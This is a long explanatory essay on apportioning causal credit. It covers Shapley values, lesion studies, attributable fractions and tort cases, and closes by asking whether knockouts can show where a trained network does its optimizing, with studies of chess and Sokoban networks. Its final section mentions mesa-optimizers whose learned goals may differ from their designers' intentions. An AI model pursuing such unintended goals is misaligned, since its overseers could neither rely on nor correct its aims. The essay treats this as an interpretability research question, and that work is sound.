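The order in which the causes were introduced doesn't determine how to divide the credit either. If the farmer added the extra seed one year and the fertilizer the next, the yield rose by 6 bags and then by 8. But the fertilizer would have added only 4 bags without the extra seed, so we can't assign credit for the second increase from its date alone.

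Sober's two questions can also have different answers when the contributions do add. Suppose one bricklayer lays 700 bricks of a wall and another lays 300, but either would have built the whole wall if the other had stayed at home. Neither man's absence would have made any difference to the wall, yet we can still count the bricks each man laid. In a lesion study, both men would appear redundant, and each would have a Shapley value of 500. An investigator could discover the true division of 700 and 300 only by watching the men work, because the coalition function contains no information about who laid which brick.

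### What an analysis of variance describes

Biologists who accept that they can't divide one person's height between genes and environment often divide the variation in height across a population instead. Lewontin objects that this changes the question. An *analysis of variance* splits the variation into components for each cause and for their interaction, and the sizes of those components depend on which genes and environments are common in that population.

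This effect can be large in the product field. Suppose one farmer uses 1 or 3 units of seed and 9 or 11 units of fertilizer, with each combination on an equal number of plots. The yields are 9, 11, 27 and 33 bags, with a variance of 105. Seed accounts for 100 of this, fertilizer for 4 and their interaction for 1. A second farmer uses 9 or 11 units of seed and 1 or 3 of fertilizer. Now fertilizer accounts for 100 and seed for 4, although both farms follow the same law, which is symmetric in the two causes. Shapley effects would reverse too, because they divide the same variance.

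The interaction accounts for less than 1% of the variance on both farms, even though the two causes combine only by multiplication. Lewontin warns against concluding from a small interaction that causes add, because the range of conditions in one population may be too narrow to show how strongly the causes interact.

He also points out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If the first farmer gives every plot 11 units of fertilizer, fertilizer no longer varies, but the variance rises from 105 to 121 because the difference between the two amounts of seed now has a larger effect.

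Lewontin recommends studying the *norm of reaction*, which lists the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. This resembles the table of a coalition function, except that each cause can have more than two levels. He gives data on how well fruit-fly larvae with different genotypes survived at three temperatures. Many of the survival curves crossed, so which genotype survived better depended on the temperature. He makes an exception to his argument for cases where the effects of genes and environment add, because an analysis of variance can then estimate how they really work.

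### Strength without division

Even when effects add, there may be no single answer to which cause is stronger. *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) gives invented heights for plants of three breeds grown with three fertilizers, where the effects of breed and fertilizer add exactly. Average height is 80, 50 or 20 depending on the fertilizer, but only 55, 50 or 45 depending on the breed. An analysis of variance therefore attributes 36 times as much of the variation to fertilizer as to breed.

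Suppose a grower starts with a third of the plants in each category and can change the proportions:

| Change | Rise in average height |
| --- | --- |
| Expensive fertilizer for 40% of plants, each of the others for 30% | 3 |
| Expensive fertilizer for half the plants, each of the others for a quarter | 7.5 |
| Genetically modified breed for two thirds of plants, each of the others for a sixth | 2.5 |
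| Genetically modified breed for all plants | 5 |

If the grower can afford either the first change or the last, changing the breed is better, despite the factor of 36. Northcott therefore defines a cause's strength as the outcome at the cause's actual level minus the outcome at a stated alternative level, under the same background conditions. The single-lesion effect is an example in which the alternative is the part's absence.

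Northcott uses this definition to argue that we can apportion responsibility for one individual's traits. For a plant of height 85, having the modified breed instead of the oldest one accounts for 10 units, and having the expensive fertilizer instead of the average one accounts for 30. He attributes the usual scepticism about this to comparing each cause with its complete absence. There would be no plant without genes or without an environment, so by that comparison each accounts for all 85 units.

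This is a good defence of saying that one cause matters more than another, as long as the speaker states the comparison. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, likewise argues against philosophers who regard degrees of causation as an illusion. But degrees of causation are not shares of the outcome. In Northcott's last comparison, genes and environment each have a strength of 85, which adds up to 170 units of height, though the plant is only 85 units tall.

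### Attributable fractions that add up to 200%

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide the burden of a disease among its causes. The *attributable fraction* of an exposure is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes calculating it by fitting a model of disease risk, reclassifying everyone as unexposed, and adding up the predicted probabilities to find how many cases would remain.

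Suppose a disease develops only in people who have both a certain gene and a certain diet. Removing the gene would prevent every case, and so would changing the diet. The gene and the diet each have an attributable fraction of 100%, so the two fractions add up to 200%.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argues that attributable fractions need not add up to 100%. In his account, a case of disease occurs when a set of component causes is complete, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. The same case therefore counts towards the fraction of every component in the set. If diet has an attributable fraction of 100%, changing the diet would prevent every case, but changing something else might also prevent them all.

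Rothman's reply is correct about prevention, and a health department would be wrong to halve both figures to make the total look right. But his defence of the fractions means accepting that they don't divide the outcome among its causes.

In 1995, Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller offered a way to divide the burden of disease among risk factors. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, explain that a *sequential attributable fraction* is the further fall in disease from removing one risk factor after removing others. Suppose a town has 100 cases of a disease, but would have 30 without exposure A, 40 without exposure B, and 10 without either.

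| Order of removal | Cases prevented by removing A | Cases prevented by removing B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 70 | 20 |
| B, then A | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 50 | 40 |

The ordinary attributable fractions, 70% and 60%, add up to 130%. The *average attributable fractions* are 50% and 40%, which add up to the 90% that removing both exposures would prevent. These averages are Shapley values, with the exposures as parts and the number of cases as the outcome. The two literatures are linked, since Keinan and colleagues' 2004 paper on MSA cites *Averaging attributable fractions in the multifactorial situation* (Gefeller, Land and Eide, 1998).

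One argument for such averages is that they summarise the effects of real interventions, since a health department could carry out the programme in either row of the table. The department should expect to prevent 50 cases by removing A only if B is equally likely to be present or absent at the time. Removing A does not prevent 50 cases in either programme, and if the department plans to remove A and leave B alone, it will prevent 70.

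The average can also lead to a bad purchase. Suppose the extra seed in the product field costs as much as 7 bags. Its share of 8 bags makes it look worth buying, but without the extra fertilizer it adds only 6. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, advises people who can fully specify a decision to solve it directly instead of relying on attribution. He thinks attribution is more useful for communication, for instance when nobody yet knows what the decision will be.

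### When somebody has to pay

A stronger argument for dividing is that some people have to. If a seed supplier and a fertilizer supplier have agreed to share the 14 extra bags, they need a way to split them even if the question of how many each caused has no answer. Courts face the same problem whenever several people cause one injury and the victim is entitled to compensation for all of it.

In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) analyse the English case *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt in 1994. The hospital that treated her was negligent in advising her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and then sought a contribution from the hospital trust.

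The court valued the damage from the fall alone at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to pay the first sum because the trust had no part in the fall. The amputation resulted from both the fall and the trust's negligence, since Mrs Webb would not have been in the hospital's care without the fall. The court assigned 25% of the second sum to the bank and 75% to the trust, whose negligence it considered much more responsible for the amputation.

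| | Bank | Hospital trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range that causation allows | £53,945 to £165,953 | £0 to £112,008 |
| Court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 |
| Shapley value | £109,949 | £56,004 |

Ferey and Dehez get the range by requiring each party to pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage its involvement added. The Shapley value splits the joint £112,008 equally. The court's division is a *weighted Shapley value*, which splits that sum in proportion to weights that someone chooses, here the degrees of responsibility.

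The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an American summary of the law, sets out the same two steps. Courts should first divide the damage by causation as far as possible, then divide each remaining joint part by responsibility. The law therefore does not rely on causation alone to divide all the damage.

The first step can still greatly change the result. Ferey and Dehez describe a boy who lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed electric wires that a company had negligently left exposed, and died. Because he was already falling, the court limited the company's liability to the value of his prospects for life and health at that moment. How badly the fall would have hurt him is a factual question, though nobody could answer it with certainty.

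Sometimes the first step gives contradictory answers. Two people might start fires that meet and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each person should pay at least the whole loss, D, because his fire would have caused it by itself. But each should also pay no more than zero, because his fire added nothing to the damage the other would have done. Under the Shapley value, each pays D/2. Ferey and Dehez use it in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* to assess each wrongdoer's "causal" contribution to such harm (the quotation marks are theirs).

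The payments must add up to the damage because the victim has to be paid exactly once. This doesn't show that the payments measure causation, and a different purpose could require a different total. Ferey and Dehez note that the best deterrent may be to charge the first wrongdoer for all the damage and the second for everything that followed the first injury. In Mrs Webb's case that would come to £277,961, far more than her loss. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021), however, finds that dividing damages by the Shapley value gives people the right incentives when they act at the same time. Both results are reasons to adopt a rule for its consequences, whether or not it measures how much each person caused.

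### Discovered or assigned?

Ferey and Dehez describe the Shapley value both as an evaluation of each wrongdoer's degree of causation and as a fair compromise. The first description suggests that the shares already exist and an investigator can discover them, while the second suggests that a rule assigns them.

Mrs Webb's case supports the second description. The bank and the trust could agree about the fall, the advice, the operation and every sum in the court's calculation, and still disagree about whether the trust should pay £56,004 or £84,006. Medical evidence about what would have happened without the fall or the advice could not settle that disagreement. *How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) presents the division as a normative question, with causation and misconduct as two possible bases.

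Still, once we have chosen the parts, the outcome, the baseline and the rule, the system's behaviour determines the shares, and an investigator can get them wrong. The farmer can check that the seed's Shapley value is 8 bags by measuring four yields, but those measurements don't support the similar-sounding claim that the seed produced 8 of the 14 extra bags.

The remaining argument for dividing an outcome is that an explicit convention is better than a hidden one. Weitze gives the example of *last-touch attribution*, in which advertisers credit a purchase entirely to the last advertisement the buyer saw, even if it had no effect. Replacing this with a stated rule makes the division easier to criticise. The argument is strongest when people are going to divide the credit anyway, as advertisers do when they allocate a budget. It is weaker in biology, where nothing has to be allocated among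 genes or brain regions, and an investigator can publish the effects of lesions without dividing them.

Reporting only one number per part can also hide how much the result depends on the rule, even if the investigator states the rule. Weitze recommends reporting a range instead, in which each cause keeps the effect it has alone and gets anywhere from none to all of the joint effect. In the product field, the seed then gets between 6 and 10 bags, and the fertilizer gets between 4 and 8. The Shapley values of 8 and 6 make the seed look more important, but a rule that gave the fertilizer all 4 joint bags would reverse the order.

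When Weitze applied this approach to a well-known experiment on how the framing of information affects people, the ranges were wide. They were narrow for an experiment on early-childhood programmes, whose design ruled out most joint effects, so the choice of rule hardly mattered there.

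## Do the Shapley axioms suit the parts of a system?

If every rule for dividing a joint outcome is a convention, the reason to choose the Shapley value is that its four axioms are reasonable. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) describes them as capturing the fairness of a division of payoffs. But nobody can treat a neuron or a gene unfairly, so each axiom needs a justification other than fairness when the players are parts of a system.

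### Efficiency

The efficiency axiom suits partners who close a business and have to divide all its money. A lesion study doesn't have to divide the whole effect among the parts, so an investigator could report that a nut and a bolt achieve 0 separately and 100 together. The axiom requires the investigator to split that joint effect between them.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that inputs with equal Shapley values can differ greatly in how much changing them affects the output. Suppose a model multiplies three independent inputs that each average zero. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 50, the output is 100. The expected output stays at 0 until all three values are known, so the inputs share the 100 equally, at 33.3 each. But adding 1 to the smallest input would double the output, while adding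 1 to the largest would raise it by only 2%. The equal shares correctly show that the model needs all three inputs, but they don't show which one to change.

Efficiency puts the shares on a common scale, which helps someone who wants to say that a gene accounts for a quarter of a cell's survival, but efficiency isn't needed just to rank the genes.

### Symmetry and the list of parts

Symmetry requires equal shares for two colleagues who make the same difference to every team, which is fair. When applied to the parts of a system, it makes the attribution depend only on the scores, even if the investigator also knows how the parts are wired. Suppose a reflex needs a sensory neuron, an interneuron and a motor neuron. Each neuron gets a Shapley value of 33.3, and would get the same value if the signal ran in the opposite direction.

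Symmetry also makes the shares depend on how the investigator divides the system into parts, since each listed part counts as one player however large it is. Suppose pump B in the cooling system has two stages and needs both to work. The investigator could list the stages separately, or an engineer could leave pump B alone and install a third pump that can also do the whole job.

| | Valve | Pump A | Pump B | Third pump |
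| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original list | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | |
| Pump B listed as two stages | 58.3 | 25 | 8.3 for each stage | |
| Third pump installed | 75 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Adding a third pump changes the machine. Each pump is now easier to replace, but the valve is still irreplaceable, so it is reasonable for the pumps' shares to fall and the valve's to rise.

Listing pump B's two stages separately doesn't change the machine, but it raises pump A's share by half. Pump B now works only once both stages have been added, so in a random order pump A is more often added before pump B works. The change is a defect if we read 16.7 as a property of pump A, but it is easier to defend if the stages can fail separately, because pump B is then more fragile than pump A and the longer list better describes the possible damage. An investigator should therefore list the units that can be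 lost independently, and be suspicious of shares based on any other list. This is difficult with brain atlases, because strokes don't follow the borders of their regions.

Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem for a model's inputs. Suppose input A alone accounts for 20 points of a prediction, input B alone accounts for 60, and together they account for 100. Their shares are 30 and 70. If we add an input C that is always identical to B, and use the conditional coalition function, in which knowing C is as good as knowing B, all three inputs get 33.3. B's share was more than twice A's and is now equal to it, although the predictions are the same. If B were a sensitive attribute and C a harmless-looking stand-in, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers.

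### Additivity

Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, which calls the additivity axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" on its list. In bargaining, it is hard to say why a player's payoff from two unrelated deals should be the sum of the payoffs from each. The axiom makes more sense for the parts of a system, because an investigator who averages a network's scores on two tasks can also average each part's shares. Additivity also speeds up estimation, as in the methods that correct a predictor's errors.

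Dropping additivity without replacing it would be worse. Kumar and colleagues point out that the other axioms permit a rule that gives nothing to parts that make no difference and splits the total equally among the others. Under that rule, two independent lamps that supply 60 and 40 units of light would each get credit for 50.

A drawback of additivity is that very different systems can have identical shares. Suppose that in one machine, parts W and X must work together to produce 100, as must Y and Z. In another machine, the pairs are W with Y and X with Z. In both machines, every part has a share of 50, and removing any one part lowers output by 100. But removing W and X together lowers output by 100 in the first machine and by 200 in the second.

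Using a different average of the marginal contributions does not help. A *semivalue* is any such average in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size, and both the Shapley and Banzhaf values are examples. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, proves that semivalues depend only on each part's total dividend from sets of each size, and not on which partners it has in those sets. Every semivalue therefore gives the two machines the same shares. Fried also calculates how much information is missing. With eight parts, such as the pairs of worm neurons, a full description takes 255 numbers if the fully lesioned system scores zero:

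| What the investigator calculates | Independent numbers obtained |
| --- | --- |
| The Shapley value | 8 |
| All semivalues | 57 |
| All semivalues, and interactions of pairs | 157 |
| The same, and interactions of three parts | 241 |
| The same, and interactions of four parts | 255 |

The interactions here are totals for each coalition size, so they contain more information than a single interaction index per pair. With three parts or fewer, the semivalues together determine the value of every coalition.

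How much this matters depends on the system. Fried measured how much of various games the semivalues can capture, as a proportion of the squared scores. With ten players, the proportion was at least 90% for most of the classic games in economics, 59% for a game in which four particular players must cooperate, and 9% for a random game. Fried expects attribution to features and components to be towards the low end of this range, but did not measure any neurons, genes or networks.

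Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, blame linearity, which is additivity plus the condition that doubling every score doubles every share. They judge a ranking by adding the parts from the top down and summing the scores after each step. They prove that changing a system's scores can make a different order best without changing any of the Shapley values. They also give two four-part systems for which the Shapley ranking is the best of the 24 possible orders, but adding their scores together gives a system whose Shapley ranking is the worst. A random search produced this example, and its scores rise and fall with no obvious pattern, so it doesn't show how often real systems behave this way.

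Fried instead blames *anonymity*, which requires that a part's name make no difference and therefore implies symmetry. Without anonymity, the Shapley values for every possible set of weights on the parts would together determine the whole coalition function. This is a useful result about the axioms, but an investigator who could calculate all those values exactly would normally have the full table already. Giving up linearity would not solve the problem by itself either, because any smooth rule that reduces 255 scores to eight numbers must lose information. Reporting the largest interactions beside the shares is a more practical remedy.

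### When a share of zero is false

The null-player axiom is the easiest to justify for parts, because there is no reason to credit a gene that never has any effect. Game theorists sometimes weaken the axiom. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) discusses *egalitarian Shapley values*, which mix the Shapley value with an equal division, so that even a player who contributes nothing receives something. This may be a decent arrangement when the players are people.

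It is a mistake to infer from the axiom that a part with a value of zero has no effect, because a part can also get zero when its effects cancel, as each spring on the needle does. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found this mistake in a published study of clinical trials, where researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

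An investigator who samples random orders already has each part's individual marginal contributions, and as a safeguard can report their spread as well as their average. A true null player's contributions are all zero, apart from measurement noise, while half of a spring's are −100 and half are +100.

Three papers from 2023 argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining predictions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that a relevant input can get zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero share. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* suggests that the cause is averaging over coalitions that should not count.

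Part of this dispute is about the word "irrelevant". In these papers, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values are enough to guarantee the prediction. Suppose a door opens only for people who have both a key and a code, and that half of people have each, independently. If somebody has the code but no key, the missing key alone guarantees that they can't get in, so the code is irrelevant under this definition. But the code has a Shapley value of +12.5 percentage points, because having it raises the chance of getting in from 25% to 50% before we know about the key. That value is a correct answer to a different question. The false zeros are a more serious objection, since someone who trusts them will overlook inputs that matter.

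Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, recommend stating in advance what "irrelevant" means. An input may be irrelevant because the model's output never depends on it, because predictions would be just as good without it, or because changing it in the world would not change the outcome. Pump A is irrelevant in one sense but not in another, since the intact machine doesn't need it but the output can still depend on it.

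### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether shares can show how a model would respond if one input changed slightly. Consider two models with a single input x that averages 0 and has a variance of 1. The first outputs 2x. The second, an example from Kumar and colleagues, outputs 2 − (x − 1)². Both average 0, and both output 2 when x is 1. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the output minus the average, so x has a share of 2 in both models. Raising x slightly from 1 would increase the first output and reduce the second, so the share doesn't show somebody with x = 1 how to get a higher output.

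Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for methods that satisfy efficiency, which they call completeness, and a form of linearity. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no test based on the shares is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at such questions. This is because a model can behave in almost any way near the input while its behaviour far away, near the baseline, keeps the shares the same.

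A partial reply is that this guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including very strange ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across a family of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Another reply is that every method makes assumptions. Sarpong and Commey treat choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep, and ask researchers to report their choice. Reporting it is sensible, but doesn't make the shares informative about small changes. They also summarise the theorem too broadly, as a result about all attribution methods. It doesn't cover gradients, which correctly describe very small changes, and the shares are reliable if the model is linear.

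The theorem doesn't apply directly to most lesion studies either, because its proof needs inputs that take more than a few distinct values, and a part is usually either intact or lesioned. But the practical advice from Bilodeau and colleagues still applies. They recommend that someone with a specific question about a model run it on the changed inputs and look at the answer. Likewise, someone who wants to know what happens without pump A should switch it off, because they can't tell from its share of 16.7 that the loss would be zero.

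*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated. If two inputs are nearly identical, one accurate model may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate model mainly on the second. No strict ranking fits both models, so an analyst may have to report a tie.

### What the alternatives give up

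Other rules avoid some of these problems by giving up one or more axioms. Applied to the same eight scores from the cooling system, they give:

| Rule | Axiom given up | Each pump | Valve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | None | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| Banzhaf value | Efficiency | 25 | 75 |
| Owen value, pumps grouped | Symmetry | 25 | 50 |
| Order-restricted, valve last | Symmetry | 0 | 100 |
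| Order-restricted, valve first | Symmetry | 50 | 0 |
| Egalitarian least core | Additivity | 0 | 100 |
| Smallest maximum error | Efficiency and additivity | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| ESENSC | Additivity | 0 | 100 |

Under the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, merging two parts never changes their combined value, but it can change the values of other parts. If the two pumps become one unit, the unit gets 50, the sum of the separate pumps' values, but the valve falls from 75 to 50.

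The *Owen value*, named after Guillermo Owen (not the Owen of the flood model), is for parts that belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. If pump B's two stages form a group, the valve gets 66.7 and pump A gets 16.7, as they did before the stages were listed separately. An investigator still has to choose the groups, and grouping the two pumps instead gives the valve 50.

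The *Myerson value*, named after Roger Myerson, is for players who can cooperate only through a network of links. It replaces each coalition's score with the sum of the scores of its connected pieces, then takes the Shapley value of these new scores. A null player in the original scores can therefore get credit for connecting two others. Lesion studies usually don't need this correction, because destroying a relay stops the signal and the measured scores already include that effect. The correction changes nothing in the cooling system, where each pump connects to the valve.

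*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines two older ways to drop symmetry. *Order-restricted values*, like asymmetric Shapley values, use only some of the orders. Weighted Shapley values split each dividend in proportion to chosen weights. Giving each stage of pump B half the weight of the other parts restores the original shares, as grouping the stages does.

Restricting the order can give extreme results with lesion data, though it seems natural for a circuit, where signals travel in one direction. All three neurons in the reflex are necessary, so the last one added gets all the credit. That is the motor neuron if the order must follow the signal, and the sensory neuron if the order is reversed. Using weights is less extreme, and Lee and colleagues suggest varying one part's weight to see how much the result depends on it. Doubling the valve's weight raises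 its share from 66.7 to 83.3.

The *least core* is based on a different idea of fairness, that each group should get at least as much as it could earn alone, or as close to this as possible. When several divisions do equally well, the *egalitarian* version is the one with the smallest sum of squared shares. In the cooling system the valve gets everything, because it can produce the full 100 with either pump alone. This division might keep a partnership together, but a pump can't threaten to leave, so it is hard to see why its contribution should be zero.

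Li and colleagues propose rules that give up both linearity and efficiency. They fit a constant and one number per part, so that adding the constant to the numbers for a coalition's parts approximates that coalition's score. Minimising the squared errors across all coalitions gives the Banzhaf value. Raising the errors to a higher power penalises large errors more, and in the limit only the largest error is minimised. In tests on 12 datasets, the fifth-power rule ranked inputs better than the best of 11 linear rules on eight. The improvement ranged from a fraction of a per cent to about a third. The results are promising, but each model had only five decision trees, and no rule was best on every dataset.

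In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) propose a method designed for speed. It averages each part's single-lesion effect with what the part achieves alone, then divides the remainder equally among the parts with at least one nonzero measure. For fifty parts, it needs only 102 measurements. The result equals the Shapley value if no dividend involves more than two parts. In the cooling system, though, both measures are zero for each pump, so ESENSC gives the pumps nothing. Hiraki and colleagues accept such zeros in exchange for needing few measurements. This is a serious drawback in biology, where many parts have a backup and also need other parts to work.

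### Choosing a rule for a purpose

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and Li and colleagues' rules are all defensible ways to rank parts before a closer study. What the scores add up to doesn't matter for a ranking, and researchers can test the ranking by experiment, as Ghorbani and Zou did when they removed the top-ranked filters from an image network.

Pruning is riskier because its success depends on which parts are removed together. In the cooling system, the two pumps have the lowest shares, but removing both stops the machine. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 result that the Shapley value can be unreliable for choosing the best subset. An engineer can still use the shares to find candidates for removal, provided she measures the effect of removing them together and recalculates the shares after each removal. Removing pump A, for example, raises pump B's share from 16.7 to 50.

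The dividends or interactions usually explain a system better than the shares alone. Kumar and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton in which a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has one of two mutations. This has the same structure as the cooling system, with the temperature in the role of the valve. Lipton argues that people prefer the temperature as an explanation because it was necessary and neither mutation was. The Shapley value also ranks the temperature first, but the single-lesion effects show directly which causes were necessary. Kumar and colleagues also cite a user study that found no evidence that explanations based on Shapley values helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct.

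The original axioms best suit assigning blame among people, although weights are easier to defend than symmetry if some people are more responsible than others. An average over imaginary orders is of little help in finding the faulty component in a machine. A mechanic can replace the suspected part and see whether the machine works.

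## Can knockouts show where a network does its optimizing?

Nobody designs the components of a trained neural network, so researchers have to find out what they do, and especially whether any of them pursues a goal. Training is itself a form of optimization, because the training program searches through possible connection strengths for ones that perform well. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that the resulting network might run an optimization of its own. They call the training program the *base optimizer* and such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. A network that classifies images is generally not a mesa-optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything itself. Mesa-optimizers matter for safety because their goals may differ from the ones their designers intended.

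A stronger claim is that a network does its optimizing in one place, meaning that one part compares possible actions or plans against a goal, while the other parts supply it with information or carry out what it selects. If this is true, an engineer could inspect that part or remove it.

### Two robots with identical lesion results

Suppose two delivery robots carry parcels across a warehouse from a loading bay to a door. Each has a camera, a route unit and a motor unit. The first robot's route unit searches for the shortest route by listing the possible routes on a map and comparing their lengths. The second robot's route unit looks up the correct turn for each junction in a table that a programmer filled in beforehand. Each robot scores 100 if all three parts work and 0 otherwise.

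Both robots therefore have the same coalition function, with v(N) = 100 and a score of 0 for the other seven coalitions. Any rule that uses only v must give the two robots the same numbers, such as a Shapley value of 33.3 for every part. More lesions wouldn't help, because all eight coalitions already have exact scores. The route unit also gets the same share as the camera, so even in the first robot the shares don't single out the part that searches.

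We can tell the robots apart by changing the task. If someone blocks a corridor, the first robot finds another route and the second drives up to the obstacle. A larger table could list the right turn for every combination of blocked corridors, but 20 corridors have about a million combinations. Success on new tasks is therefore stronger evidence of search when a table of all the answers would be implausibly large.

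### What would count as evidence

Several kinds of experiment on the route unit would bear on the claim:

| Experiment | If the unit searches | If the unit holds a table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage the unit partially | Tasks that need more foresight suffer more | Any task that uses a missing entry suffers |
| Disable the unit and test the camera and motor separately | Both still work | Both still work |
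| Cover the camera, but send the unit's normal signals to the motor | The robot reaches the door | The robot reaches the door |
| Edit what the unit stores | A new destination produces a whole new route | A new entry changes one turn |

If knocking out a unit leaves the camera and motor working, and restoring that unit's signals alone restores the robot's behaviour, this helps to locate the part that chooses the route. But a lookup table of routes would pass both tests, so evidence that the unit searches for a route has to come from graded damage or from edits.

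Graded damage needs a control, because performance can fall as routes get longer even in a robot that never plans. If each entry in the second robot's table has an even chance of being wiped, for example, that robot completes a two-turn route with probability 1/4 and an eight-turn route with probability 1/256. A fairer test would compare routes with the same number of turns, some heading straight for the door and some first leading away from it.

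Edits need a control too, because rewiring the robot's motor can also redirect it. An edit to a search should change turns far ahead, including ones the engineer did not specify.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without that search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve these. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

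The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues altered each board slightly, in a way that changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the network's run on the original board. In layer 10 of 15, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Copying those for the most sensitive square in each puzzle with no obvious connection to the first move or the alteration would, on average, have reduced that 50% only to about 37%.

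A much smaller lesion also had a large effect. One attention head in a late layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single link to zero usually did more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 links together. In more than 10% of puzzles, zeroing the single link would have reduced a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. In puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the signals leaving the third move's square in the heads for the piece that would land there. This did at least as much damage in 60% of those puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

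These controls make it unlikely that the lesions just disrupted the network in general. But Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also used only difficult puzzles, so the results don't show whether lesions do more damage when a puzzle requires more foresight. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves. This is closer to a search, although a search also has to choose among the sequences by how good they are.

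A network can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, but most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When the team adjusted the activations to counteract this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

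Such puzzles could easily mislead a lesion study that scores only the move played. In a simplified version, the parts are look-ahead and the preference for safety, and the correct move scores 100:

| Intact parts | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 |
| Look-ahead only | 100 |
| Preference for safety only | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

Look-ahead has a single-lesion effect of 0 because the intact network already plays the wrong move. The Shapley value is 50 for look-ahead and −50 for the preference for safety.

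### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a type of network that plays Sokoban well, although its designers gave it no model of how the game works. The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move.

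In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained *linear probes* (simple classifiers) to predict from the network's activations where the player would go and where each box would move. For each type of prediction, they designed 200 levels in which the player or a box could take a short route or a long one. The network normally chose the short route. To make it choose the long route, they edited the activations to mark the squares on the short route as never used and to mark the first step of the long route. As a control, they made edits of the same size using probes with random weights.

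| Edited layer | Player takes the long route | Random control | Box takes the long route | Random control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits specified only the first step of the long route, and the network produced the remaining steps, as one would expect if it plans. But the edits worked in every layer, so they don't show that one layer does the planning.

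These levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, edited the predicted directions of boxes on difficult standard levels and changed the network's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when they counted success in any possible new direction that did not obviously ruin the level. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. A table of stored moves could also recover if it had an entry for the new position, so recovery alone does not prove that the network was searching.

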